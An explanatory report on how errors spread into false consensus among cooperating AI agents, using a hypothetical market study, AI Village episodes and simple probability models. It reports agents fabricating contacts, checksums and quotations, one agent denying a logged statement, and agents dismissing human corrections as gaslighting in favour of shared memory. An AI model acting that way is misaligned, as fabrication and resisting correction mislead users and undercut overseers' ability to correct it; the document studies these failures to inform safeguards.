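# Error reinforcement among cooperating AI agents as a risk for AI-run research and organizations

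## What it means for cooperating agents to share a false belief

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps toward a goal. Some companies now run several agents together as an agent organization, a group with roles and shared records that works toward a common goal. Such a group can go wrong in a way that a lone agent cannot, when one agent states something false, others use it in their own work, and eventually the whole group treats it as settled. Error reinforcement is the process by which agents repeat one another's mistakes, build on them and grow more confident in them. If it ends in a stable state where most agents accept the same false claim, the group has reached a false consensus.

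An agent "believes" a claim, as the word is used here, when it relies on that claim in its work, for example by putting a number into a calculation or writing a plan that only makes sense if the claim is true. This usage doesn't require settling whether a language model really believes anything. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors cascade through groups of agents, likewise distinguishes adopting a claim as a premise from merely repeating its words.

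### What an agent can see

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, the model becomes an agent when software around it runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web search or a code editor, observes the result, and starts again. At each turn the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Information outside the window doesn't affect the next step until something brings it in.

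The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and documents, shows what typically fills that window. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how each agent starts a session with a prompt that states its identity, tools and current goal, and includes recent chat messages, its memory file and a short history of its computer use. After 40 actions, the agent chooses what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

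Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them. Kozobarich observed that agents often catch a false memory within a session by checking their action logs, but that after enough rounds of summarizing, only the conclusion is left and agents start the next session assuming it is true. Gaps in the record can also lead to confabulation, in which an agent states something made-up but plausible as fact, without intending to deceive.

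Agents pass work to one another through direct messages, through forms with fixed fields, or by reading and writing the same files. In many coding tools, a lead agent splits a job into parts and starts worker agents to do them. The workers are often copies of the same model with different instructions. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an industry event where Clement Pang, who builds software for running many agents, recommended organizing them like a company. Pang's agents have specialist roles and a written specification stored outside any one agent's context window. A long-running agent can brief a new one and then stop running.

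An agent that receives work from another agent has only the text it was sent and the files it opens. It does not have the pages the sender read or the sender's reasons for hesitating, unless the sender wrote them down. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot sends a travel-booking agent a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport and seat class, and the booking agent fills in both wrongly, based on what is usual for executives. A form with empty fields would have made the agent stop and ask, but a form helps less when every field is filled and one of the values is wrong.

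### A wrong figure in a market study

In a hypothetical case, a maker of commercial dishwashers asks five agents whether it should sell repair contracts to restaurants in a neighboring country. The agents are a lead, a market researcher, a pricing analyst, a report writer and a reviewer.

The researcher finds a trade association's table showing a total of €84 million spent on dishwasher repairs. The total covers five years, but the researcher mistakes it for an annual figure. It flags some doubt in its message to the lead, which reads "about €84 million a year, though the period is not quite clear from the table."

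Then the researcher condenses its notes and copies the result into the shared project document: "Market size: €84 million per year (trade association)." This line leaves out the warning but keeps the citation. Because the citation points to a real table, the line looks better supported than the original message did.

The pricing analyst opens the shared document but not the table. The analyst assumes that the firm can win 5% of the €84 million market, which would bring in €4.2 million a year. It also divides the €84 million by the country's 14,000 restaurants, gets €6,000 each, and adds that this seems reasonable for a busy kitchen. The analyst had nothing to compare the €6,000 with, so this remark only looks like a check. The report writer copies both numbers. The reviewer compares the draft with the shared document and the pricing sheet, finds that they match, and approves the draft.

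Finally the lead sends the human manager a status report, its own account of what the agents have done and found. It reads: "Market of €84 million a year, confirmed across research, pricing and review. Expected revenue €4.2 million." Running the service would cost €2 million a year, so the manager is inclined to go ahead. But the real market is €16.8 million a year. A 5% share would bring in €840,000, and the service would lose more than €1 million a year.

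Four more agents handled the figure after the first, and none of them opened the table. To find the mistake, the manager would have to look beyond the status report and trace the number to its source through the work records (the code, logs, data and action histories behind a report).

### Four histories behind the same sentence

The manager could have read that same sentence after quite different events, and the differences decide how much the agents' agreement is worth.

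Suppose first that a second researcher had opened the table independently and read it correctly. The project document would contain two figures, €84 million and €16.8 million, and somebody would have to explain the gap. A mistake made by only one agent does harm if nobody else checks, but it doesn't create agreement that could mislead anyone.

Now suppose that three researchers read the table without any contact, and all three mistake the five-year total for an annual one because the model they all run on misreads the table's layout. Mistakes that different agents or models tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors. Here the agents agree, and each checked the table for itself.

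In the story above, one agent made the mistake and the others adopted it. A mistake can spread this way through a shared file, without any discussion, or through conformity, an agent's tendency to take the majority's answer over its own.

A deliberate lie is a different case. The researcher might write €84 million while its own notes show the correct figure, perhaps because its instructions reward finding large markets. Other agents can contradict a single lie just as they can a single mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test that relies on such contradictions. A listening agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, a false one would sooner or later contradict an honest one. Newer models made better use of these contradictions.

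A lie becomes persuasive when honest agents repeat it. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying a false claim after the deceiver had left the group. From then on, the group is passing on a mistake, whatever the motive of the agent that started it. Several liars acting together could also fake agreement, but that is a problem of security and motive, and it calls for different remedies than the errors of agents that are trying to cooperate.

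Correlated errors and passed-on mistakes therefore make agreement misleading. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the market exceeds €50 million a year, and each is right nine times in ten. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If two of them copy the first, the answer is always unanimous and is wrong once in ten cases. A unanimous vote looks the same to the manager in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about voting in general, noting that an identical vote share can come from separate assessments or from one early wrong message that spread.

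Real groups fall between those extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among ten language models acting as judges, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The effective number of agents is the number of fully independent judges such a group is worth. The standard formula for it is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For ten judges that gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With r fixed at 0.21, adding judges can never raise the effective number above 4.8. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers.

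Copies of one model can behave very much alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their code branches the same name. That was harmless, but a shared misreading of a table would arise in much the same way.

The best evidence here on mistakes that pass between agents comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They compared 3,211 multi-round debates among agents that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Problems tended to start in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. The models were open-weight, some of them small, and the tasks were test questions, so the percentages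 will not carry over to a firm's research department. The more useful finding is that agents made ordinary mistakes in both groups and then, in the failed debates, did not recover from them.

The final decision-maker may also fail to correct a shared false belief. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how several analysts' endorsement of one rumor can pass for independent corroboration. In one arrangement, the final decision-maker could check the agents' interpretations against the original evidence but still accepted unsupported conclusions. A manager cannot count on the agents to flag the problem, either. Every model that Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the models did not tend to act on this unless prompted.

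### Agents as researchers, reviewers, managers and clerks

Developers and firms are already giving agents work in which such errors would matter. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

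Agents also review one another's work. In a search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic had 45 agents post their findings on a shared forum and assess one another's, with a separate agent deciding whether each finding was new and valid. Lead agents act as managers, splitting up jobs and assigning them, and software suppliers now sell them for use across departments. The most common work is probably clerical. Reid and colleagues found agents turning submitted documents into structured data, answering customers from a handbook, and sorting help-desk tickets. At a plant of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), more than 80 agents jointly decide which box goes to which point on the production line, and when.

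OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. According to a survey cited by Xinhua, 40.3% of Chinese enterprises used agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024.

Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another, and that in many systems only one agent was active at a time. But they noted that agents working for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The false figure in the dishwasher case spread this way, and it would have done so even if nobody had set out to build a team of agents.

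### The decision

Someone considering handing work to a group of agents has to decide what to delegate, with which checks, and on what evidence.

The first part depends on the work. A checkable task has a clear test of success, such as a proof that a computer can verify. A hard-to-supervise task lacks clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when judging it. The market study has both. Anyone can compare the €84 million with the table, but whether the firm should enter the market is a judgment that can't be checked this way. It would be reasonable to delegate the search for figures but not the recommendation.

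A manager who repeats all of the agents' work saves no time by delegating it. But opening the source behind the one number the plan depends on takes a few minutes. The reviewer in the example instead compared three documents that all relied on the same line.

The evidence is the hardest part to get because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents that pass every individual test can still fail as a system once they interact. The dishwasher maker would need to know how often its own five agents, with their shared document and their reviewer, end up agreeing on a misread number in this kind of work.

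## What deployed groups of agents have shown so far

Much of the detailed public evidence on how agents behave together over months comes from the AI Village. In several cases there, the agents held on to a false belief, or gave up a true one, even though they could have checked it.

### The AI Village

The charity AI Digest started the Village in April 2025 with four agents that worked two hours a day. By late August 2026 the main group had 27 agents, each running on a different model, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*. Kozobarich reports that they now work eight hours a day.

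Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the setup as of June 2026. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, a Google account and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Staff post a goal in the group chat, such as organizing a park cleanup or competing to sell merchandise. They then send one to four messages a week, because they want to see what the agents do when left alone. In the first months, any viewer could also write in the chat. Some viewers helped the agents, some sent them on random errands, and a few trolled them.

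Each of the 40 actions between memory updates can be as small as a click or a chat message. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a profile of one agent, records 96 computer actions an hour, so that agent condenses its experience about every 25 minutes and drops the rest of its context. The original chat still exists, and an agent can use a search tool to ask about a range of dates. Another model then reads the full chat from that period and answers.

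### The list of 93 contacts

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. When they needed guests, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3, which had already invented a budget and a telephone for the project, made up a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to make a file and created an empty one with the number 93 in its name.

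All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the other agents and the help desk.

The agents could have asked o3 where the names came from, or asked it for one name. Instead they searched for the list, which could not prove the belief wrong, because finding nothing only meant that the list was still missing. The empty file probably made this worse, since an agent would expect to find such a file if somebody had lost the data.

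AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline page, adds that o3 reported checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. The page also places the list a week before the agents chose a park for the event, while the recap places it afterwards. But the page quotes a message that an administrator sent the agents on day 73 of the Village. The administrator told them that they had not lost any sign-ups, and that one of them had probably made up the loss before all of them recorded it in memory.

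AI Digest attributes the slow effect of the corrections to the other agents, which tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into memory, so each new session began with the list recorded as fact. The open chat may also have contributed. Viewers had been using it to urge the agents to look at pictures of cats, and an agent had little reason to give one stranger's message more weight than its own notes.

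Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the time lost at more than eight hours per agent. At two hours a day, that is over four working days, or about a sixth of the 48 hours listed in the timeline for the whole project. The event still took place, with 23 guests.

The list seems to have started with a habit peculiar to o3. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that when o3 lacked real data, it often filled in plausible placeholders and later forgot that it had invented them. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after months of such episodes. The Claude agents made things up far less often but spent just as long looking for the list. A team of mostly reliable agents can still waste days because of one unreliable member if the others don't question what it tells them.

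### The saboteur's confession

In March 2026 AI Digest asked the agents, by then twelve, to build a browser game together while some secretly worked against the rest. Under the rules in *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!*, every agent privately rolled a virtual die each morning, and any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the code without anyone noticing. The others could call a meeting and vote a suspect out until the next day.

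According to Kozobarich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself away by mentioning in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped chat log, Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents looked for the message and could not find it. Opus 4.5 apologized for spreading unverified information, although it had been right. By the end of the day, the group no longer trusted its own records.

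Here one agent promptly checked the log, which settled the question, but the others treated a confident denial as equally good evidence. Sonnet's argument was persuasive because private memory is separate from the chat, although that had nothing to do with what Sonnet had posted. The agents that failed to find the message may have looked only at recent chat, which is all that the prompt normally includes. Reading the original message in the full log would have shown them what Sonnet had posted.

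The rules told saboteurs to hide their role, so the denial is weak evidence of how cooperating agents behave. The honest agents' behavior matters more, because they gave up a correct conclusion that they could prove.

The agents also voted to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how GPT-5 became a suspect after technical problems made it quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the uneven spacing in a script GPT-5 had written into the letters E and G, and found the word "egg". Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologized.

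DeepSeek produced a 14-letter string that contained "EGG" twice. A random string of that length, with E and G equally likely, would contain the word 1.5 times on average, because it could start at 12 places with a one-in-eight chance at each. Any agent that tried the same decoding on another agent's file would probably have found "EGG" there too.

### The document that humans said did not exist

In another of Kozobarich's cases, the agents came to believe in a document that did not exist and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them there was no such document, the agents took this for gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search and a debate over whether there was anything to find, but a search for something that one of them had made up would have left the same records.

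The people overseeing the agents gave them a direct answer, the best check they could have had, but the agents trusted their shared memory more. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", and called the incident a formative moment.

Kozobarich adds that the agents usually accept human corrections but may resist when a correction contradicts the group's recorded history. A false consensus that has lasted for a while is part of that history. Something similar happened during the egg game, after the agents voted out a member that had stopped working properly. An administrator explained that the fault was technical. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one noted in its memory that the member had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

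Kozobarich gives no date for the missing document and does not name the agents that searched for it. The story is so similar to the contact list story that both may come from the same event, although one search lasted one day and the other lasted four.

A clearer sign that the problem has outlasted the early models comes from August 2026. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a spectator called floomf2653, uses the Village's recordings to reconstruct a dispute over a loan. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and other users wanted it to pay the money back. GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the others' well-being, labeled their messages a coordinated pressure campaign, and the label went into the agents' memories. Opus 4.5 had passed on one of the requests for repayment. The next day it saw its message, did not remember sending it, and concluded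 that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 agreed, because an impersonation fitted the campaign it had described. The agents then drafted a public post about the supposed impersonation.

The spectator checked the recording of the previous day's session, which showed Opus 4.5 sending the message, but the agents relied on their memories. This is one viewer's reading of a messy episode, and the agents had some reason to be suspicious, because someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account.

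### A shop with a manager

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's office. In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic added a manager agent that could refuse the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers. The manager corrected the shopkeeper only some of the time. It refused more than a hundred requests but approved about eight times as many, and although discounts fell, refunds and store credits rose.

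### Mistakes the agents caught

The Village agents also correct one another. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, another machine-written summary, describes two cases from February 2026. The agents had long believed that only an administrator could switch on GitHub's free web hosting for their projects, until an administrator explained that whoever had created a project could do it. Claude Opus 4.6 then switched on hosting for one of its own projects and corrected the claim in 18 files of the agents' handbook. In the same week, Opus 4.5 discovered that it had made up a quotation it attributed to a reader, and removed it before publication.

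The belief about web hosting was as widespread as the one about the contact list, and a human contradicted both. The difference may be that an agent could quickly test the claim about hosting and see it work. The agents had no comparable way to confirm that the list had never existed.

In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 caught an error in Sonnet 4.5's final report on a campaign to win Twitter followers. Sonnet wrote that it had started with 236 followers, but it had started with 190. It finished with 254, so it had gained 64 followers, not 18. The reviewer in the dishwasher case missed the same kind of error.

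The egg game came closest to producing a success rate. The agents scanned new code for forbidden words and required two reviewers for every change. According to the game's summary, only two eggs got through in more than 300 proposed changes, but most of those changes contained no egg. The summary mentions eleven separate attempts, so two out of eleven is a fairer figure, although that count comes from a list of highlights and may be incomplete. One of the two eggs was a shape that Opus 4.6 drew using only numbers in the page's styling code, which a scan for words could not detect. The team declared its defense perfect several times while that shape was in the game.

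Agents can also benefit from copying one another. When the agents competed to complete online games, they announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. Tekofsky reports that when AI Digest repeated the exercise without a shared chat, the agents stayed with the first games they found.

### What a firm or laboratory can infer

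These stories can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because AI Digest's staff have far more material than they can read, and they write about the parts that strike them. Sonnet 4.5 alone took more than 143,000 computer actions in 303 days. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, which compares the Village with an incident in which OpenAI's research agents organized themselves around goals of their own, states that it selected the observations that matched.

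The few counts that exist don't directly measure how often agents reinforce one another's errors. AI Digest reports that during one week in September 2025, the agents found that 48% of the bugs they had reported could not be reproduced. That suggests they often blamed the software for their own mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of those false reports other agents believed. According to AI Digest's profile of Sonnet 4.5, other agents agreed to 94% of the 35 requests it made, and it agreed to 89% of the 93 it received. The agents clearly tend to agree to one another's requests, but most of those requests may have been sensible.

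A manager could reasonably object that the Village is very different from a well-run firm. Nobody was waiting for the agents' results, and the staff deliberately avoided intervening. An employer would have stopped the search for the contact list on the first day and deleted the list from the agents' memories. The most wasteful incident also began with o3, a model from April 2025, and Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2 has not shown the same failings. Finally, the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one long memory, so a strange habit may come from that copy's past experience rather than from the model itself.

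The Village's agents work more like an office when the task is clear. In November 2026 they began a census of the world's AI agents. Every entry needed a public page, evidence that an AI was behind it and a dated recent action, and no agent could review an entry it had found. The agents had published 2,021 entries by November 20, but AI Digest's profile includes no error rate for them.

But the failures did not depend on the task being a party or a game. Firms that run agents for long periods also use condensed memories, shared files and messages that drop the sender's doubts. To test whether the Village's own software was holding the agents back, AI Digest ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool. Over four months it noticed no major difference in competence, according to Binksmith. The Village also had advantages that many firms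 will lack, including complete recordings and spectators who pointed out mistakes. False claims also kept spreading among agents other than o3. In October 2025, Tekofsky writes, several Claude agents turned a charity's refusal into a claim that the charity was using their software. Agents have also adopted a group's false claims in controlled experiments.

The objections are right that the Village doesn't show how often teams of agents fail. A laboratory can't use it to estimate whether a shared false belief will arise once a week or once a year, and its older cases probably make current models look worse than they are. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and warns against generalizing from them.

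Existence proofs still help in judging a plan's safeguards. Suppose the dishwasher maker decides that its agents can be trusted because they keep full logs and the manager can always correct them. In one case from the Village, agents doubted a correct log, and in another they rejected a correct statement from the people in charge. The manager should therefore test both safeguards on the firm's own agents before relying on them. One possible test is to plant a false figure in the project document, correct it, and check a few days later which version the agents are using.

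The manager might also ask whether the job needs a team. A single agent has no other agents to mislead, and AI Digest has given some of the Village's goals to one agent working alone. Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group, though there were only a few such trials.

Researchers could get better numbers on shared errors, because AI Digest has given them access to more than a year of transcripts. Its staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. To study shared errors in a similar way, researchers could list every false claim an agent made, then record how many other agents adopted it and how long it lasted. They would have to include claims that another agent corrected within minutes.

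## How one error spreads through a team of agents

The AI Village showed that a group of agents can hold on to a false belief for days, but not how often this is likely to happen. Three short calculations help estimate the risk in a long chain of work, a vote, and a discussion in which most agents start out wrong. Most of the inputs are illustrative, so the exact results matter less than which inputs change them most.

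### A chain of fifty steps

Suppose that a job takes n steps and that each step builds on the last. At each step an agent makes a mistake with probability e, and a checker catches and fixes a share d of those mistakes. A mistake then survives the step with probability e(1 − d). If the steps are independent of one another, the job ends without an error with probability

(1 − e(1 − d))^n

If a job has fifty steps and each has a 2% chance of introducing an error, only about 36% of jobs (0.98^50) will be free of errors without checks. Checkers that catch 80% of the mistakes raise that share to 82%. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same blind spots. If that lowers the catch rate to 40%, only 55% of jobs will be error-free.

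| Steps | No checks | Checkers catch 40% | Checkers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 55% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 9% | 45% |

A second checker helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 40% of mistakes independently, together they catch 64%, and 70% of fifty-step jobs finish with no uncaught mistakes. If both miss the same mistakes, 55% do, the same as with one checker.

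The formula assumes that every mistake a checker catches gets fixed, and that checkers never introduce errors into correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) drops both assumptions. A check then improves a job only if it repairs more steps than it damages. If the checkers catch 80% of mistakes but the agents fix only three quarters of those, the share of error-free jobs falls from 82% to 67%. If the checkers also flag 5% of the correct steps, and a fifth of the resulting changes introduce an error, the share falls to 41%, not much better than with no checkers.

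Dastidar's company, which sells an AI business analyst, tested its own product. The automatic check flagged about 20% of the incorrect spreadsheets, and about three quarters of those were then fixed. The company saw no case where a false alarm did damage. Checkers no better than this at each of the fifty steps would raise the share of error-free jobs from 36% to only 42%.

The catch rate also depends on where in the chain the check happens. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain much like the dishwasher maker's, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer that could not see the sources. They altered 346 figures from company filings just after the researcher extracted them, then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's notes but only 50.9% in the reviewed report. By then,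 a wrong cost could have become a growth rate and then a sentence about supply problems.

In another test, a program compared the agents' figures with the source data. When it did this after every handoff, 16.2% of the altered figures survived into the final report. When it did so only at the end, 58.4% survived, close to the 60.7% that survived with no check. This difference is partly due to the test's design, because no agent was left to correct the errors flagged at the end. The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the altered figures. In about a third of all the cases that the program caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one.

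Catch rates measured with planted errors may not apply to the errors agents make themselves. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) reports that a model used as a checker accepted natural and planted mistakes at different rates. Agents' error rates also varied with the situation, and a calculation that allowed for this predicted failures much better than one that used a single average rate. A manager who measures the error rate e on easy steps will therefore overestimate how many jobs finish without errors.

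The formula may overstate the risk of failure. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls its version a coarse upper bound on failure, because later agents can partly make up for earlier mistakes. Even without checks, nearly 40% of the figures Singh and Pawar altered disappeared before the final report.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) even found improvement along the chain. Agents wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, each revising what the earlier ones had written. In chains of three, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although factual accuracy also slipped, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and could draw on its own knowledge of a well-known topic, which the dishwasher maker's analyst could not do for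 an obscure table. But the improvement may reflect the choice of model for the final step rather than the revising. The last agent's score is the same as the average score of Llama 3, one of the three models, and the numbers of outputs per model fit a design in which Llama always went last.

### What ten opinions are worth

A manager could also give the same question to ten agents and count the votes. This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. A short derivation gives the effective number of agents, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim used for their ten judges.

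Score each agent 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each agent errs with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p). If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the covariance of each pair is r × p(1 − p). The average score of N agents combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N², so its variance is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For M independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p) / M. Setting the two variances equal gives M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for several answers to one question, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

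With a correlation of r = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred agents would be equivalent to 1.98, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Beyond the first few agents, a manager gains much more from lowering the correlation than from adding votes.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority is right, so the accuracy of ten such agents may differ from that of two. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the pattern of shared errors matters too. Suppose eleven agents (an odd number, to avoid ties) are each right 80% of the time. They all copy one agent's answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. The correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.8, but the majority is right 89% of the time because voting is very accurate on the questions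 they answer independently.

Now suppose that nobody copies, but a fifth of the questions are misleading. Each agent is wrong 77% of the time on those and 6% of the time on the rest. Each agent is still right about 80% of the time overall, the correlation between their errors is still 0.5, and the effective number of independent agents is still 1.8. But the majority is now right only 80% of the time, no better than one agent. On the misleading questions, it is right about 2% of the time, compared with 23% for a single agent.

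If the trade association's table in the dishwasher case poses that sort of question, asking more agents makes the wrong answer more certain. The manager could not identify which figures are at risk from an average correlation for the whole team. A small set of questions with known answers that resemble the confusing parts of the job would be more useful.

### When a few correct agents can win the argument

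In both examples the agents vote without talking. Discussion could help if an agent that noticed the five-year total pointed it out, or hurt if that agent gave in to the others. Some earlier experiments found that discussion helped, and others found that it hurt. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that explains how both can happen.

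In one model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees what the others state. When the majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, the agent withholds its dissent with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. An agent that does this then internalizes the majority's answer, adopting it as its private answer, with probability a. If the agent does speak up, others who see the disagreement may reconsider and some wrong agents become right, but the dissenter may also reconsider and become wrong. The net correction rate g is the gain from wrong agents becoming right minus the loss from dissenters becoming wrong.

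Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and only a small share Z of the agents has the right answer. In each round, the correct minority loses c × a × Z because some of its members give in and change their minds. It gains (1 − c) × g × Z because others speak up. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, so that (1 − c)g > ca. Rearranging gives the critical withholding rate:

c < g / (g + a)

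Mansuri and colleagues illustrate this with a = 0.5 and g = 0.6. The value of g comes from agents that always reconsider when everyone they can see disagrees, and then reach the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. The critical rate is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. In a group of a thousand agents with ten correct ones, a withholding rate of 40% would raise the number of correct agents to an average of 11.6 after one round and 13.5 after two. At 70%, the number would fall to 8.3 and then 6.9.

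Above the critical rate, a group that starts out mostly right can end up right, but a wrong majority tends to stay wrong. Withholding alone doesn't cause this, because if silent dissenters keep their private answers (a = 0), the right answer can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. If reconsidering doesn't help (g ≤ 0), a small correct minority cannot grow even when every agent speaks up.

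Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on a hidden profile task, in which the shared facts point to the wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling what individuals know. Five agents formed a hiring panel. A typical agent could see four findings in favor of the weaker candidate and three in favor of the stronger one. All the notes together favored the stronger candidate by 11 to 8. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private notes. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its answer in private.

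Some teams were told to answer honestly, in an instruction that included the line "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Others were told to value cohesion, and a third set received neither instruction. Agents withheld more under the cohesion instruction and less under the honesty instruction. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three other task sets, including one on medical diagnosis, but was unclear on the third, where reconsidering did more harm than good.

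To test whether withholding itself affected the gain from discussion, the researchers also controlled it directly in four of the models. When their software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain nearly vanished. When it published every private answer, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. The other three already stated their private answers publicly, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

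Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but they were still above their critical rates under all three instructions because they more often adopted the majority's answer. When the researchers switched reasoning off or turned it down in six models, all six gained more from discussion. Reasoning models also tended to reveal the notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, revealed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion.

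This means that an instruction to speak up may not be enough. For instance, if a is 0.9 and g is 0.2, the critical rate is 0.18, so a team that withholds 30% of the time would be unlikely to recover. Switching reasoning off isn't necessarily the answer, because the agents would then do the rest of their work less well.

The word "internalize" may also make the agents sound more submissive than they were. In most of the rounds where a reasoning model sided with the majority, the evidence it could see also favored the majority, so changing its answer was a sensible response to misleading evidence. The remedy then is to get the missing facts to the agents. The equations don't account for new facts reaching the agents, so they underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. Real teams recovered when decisive notes became known.

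The experiment also differs greatly from office work, since the discussions were short and the agents in each team ran on the same model. Nor can we tell from the logs whether dissent caused the other agents to reconsider. The formula is most useful to a manager for diagnosing a team's errors. When private answers are better than public ones, the team is suppressing dissent. If the private answers are wrong too, the agents probably lack a fact or are misreading one.

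### What happens to a planted error

*From Spark to Fire* traces how one false claim at a time spreads through a whole team of agents. It defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that have adopted the claim rises above a preset threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. An error that many agents repeat at first but the team quickly corrects therefore doesn't count.

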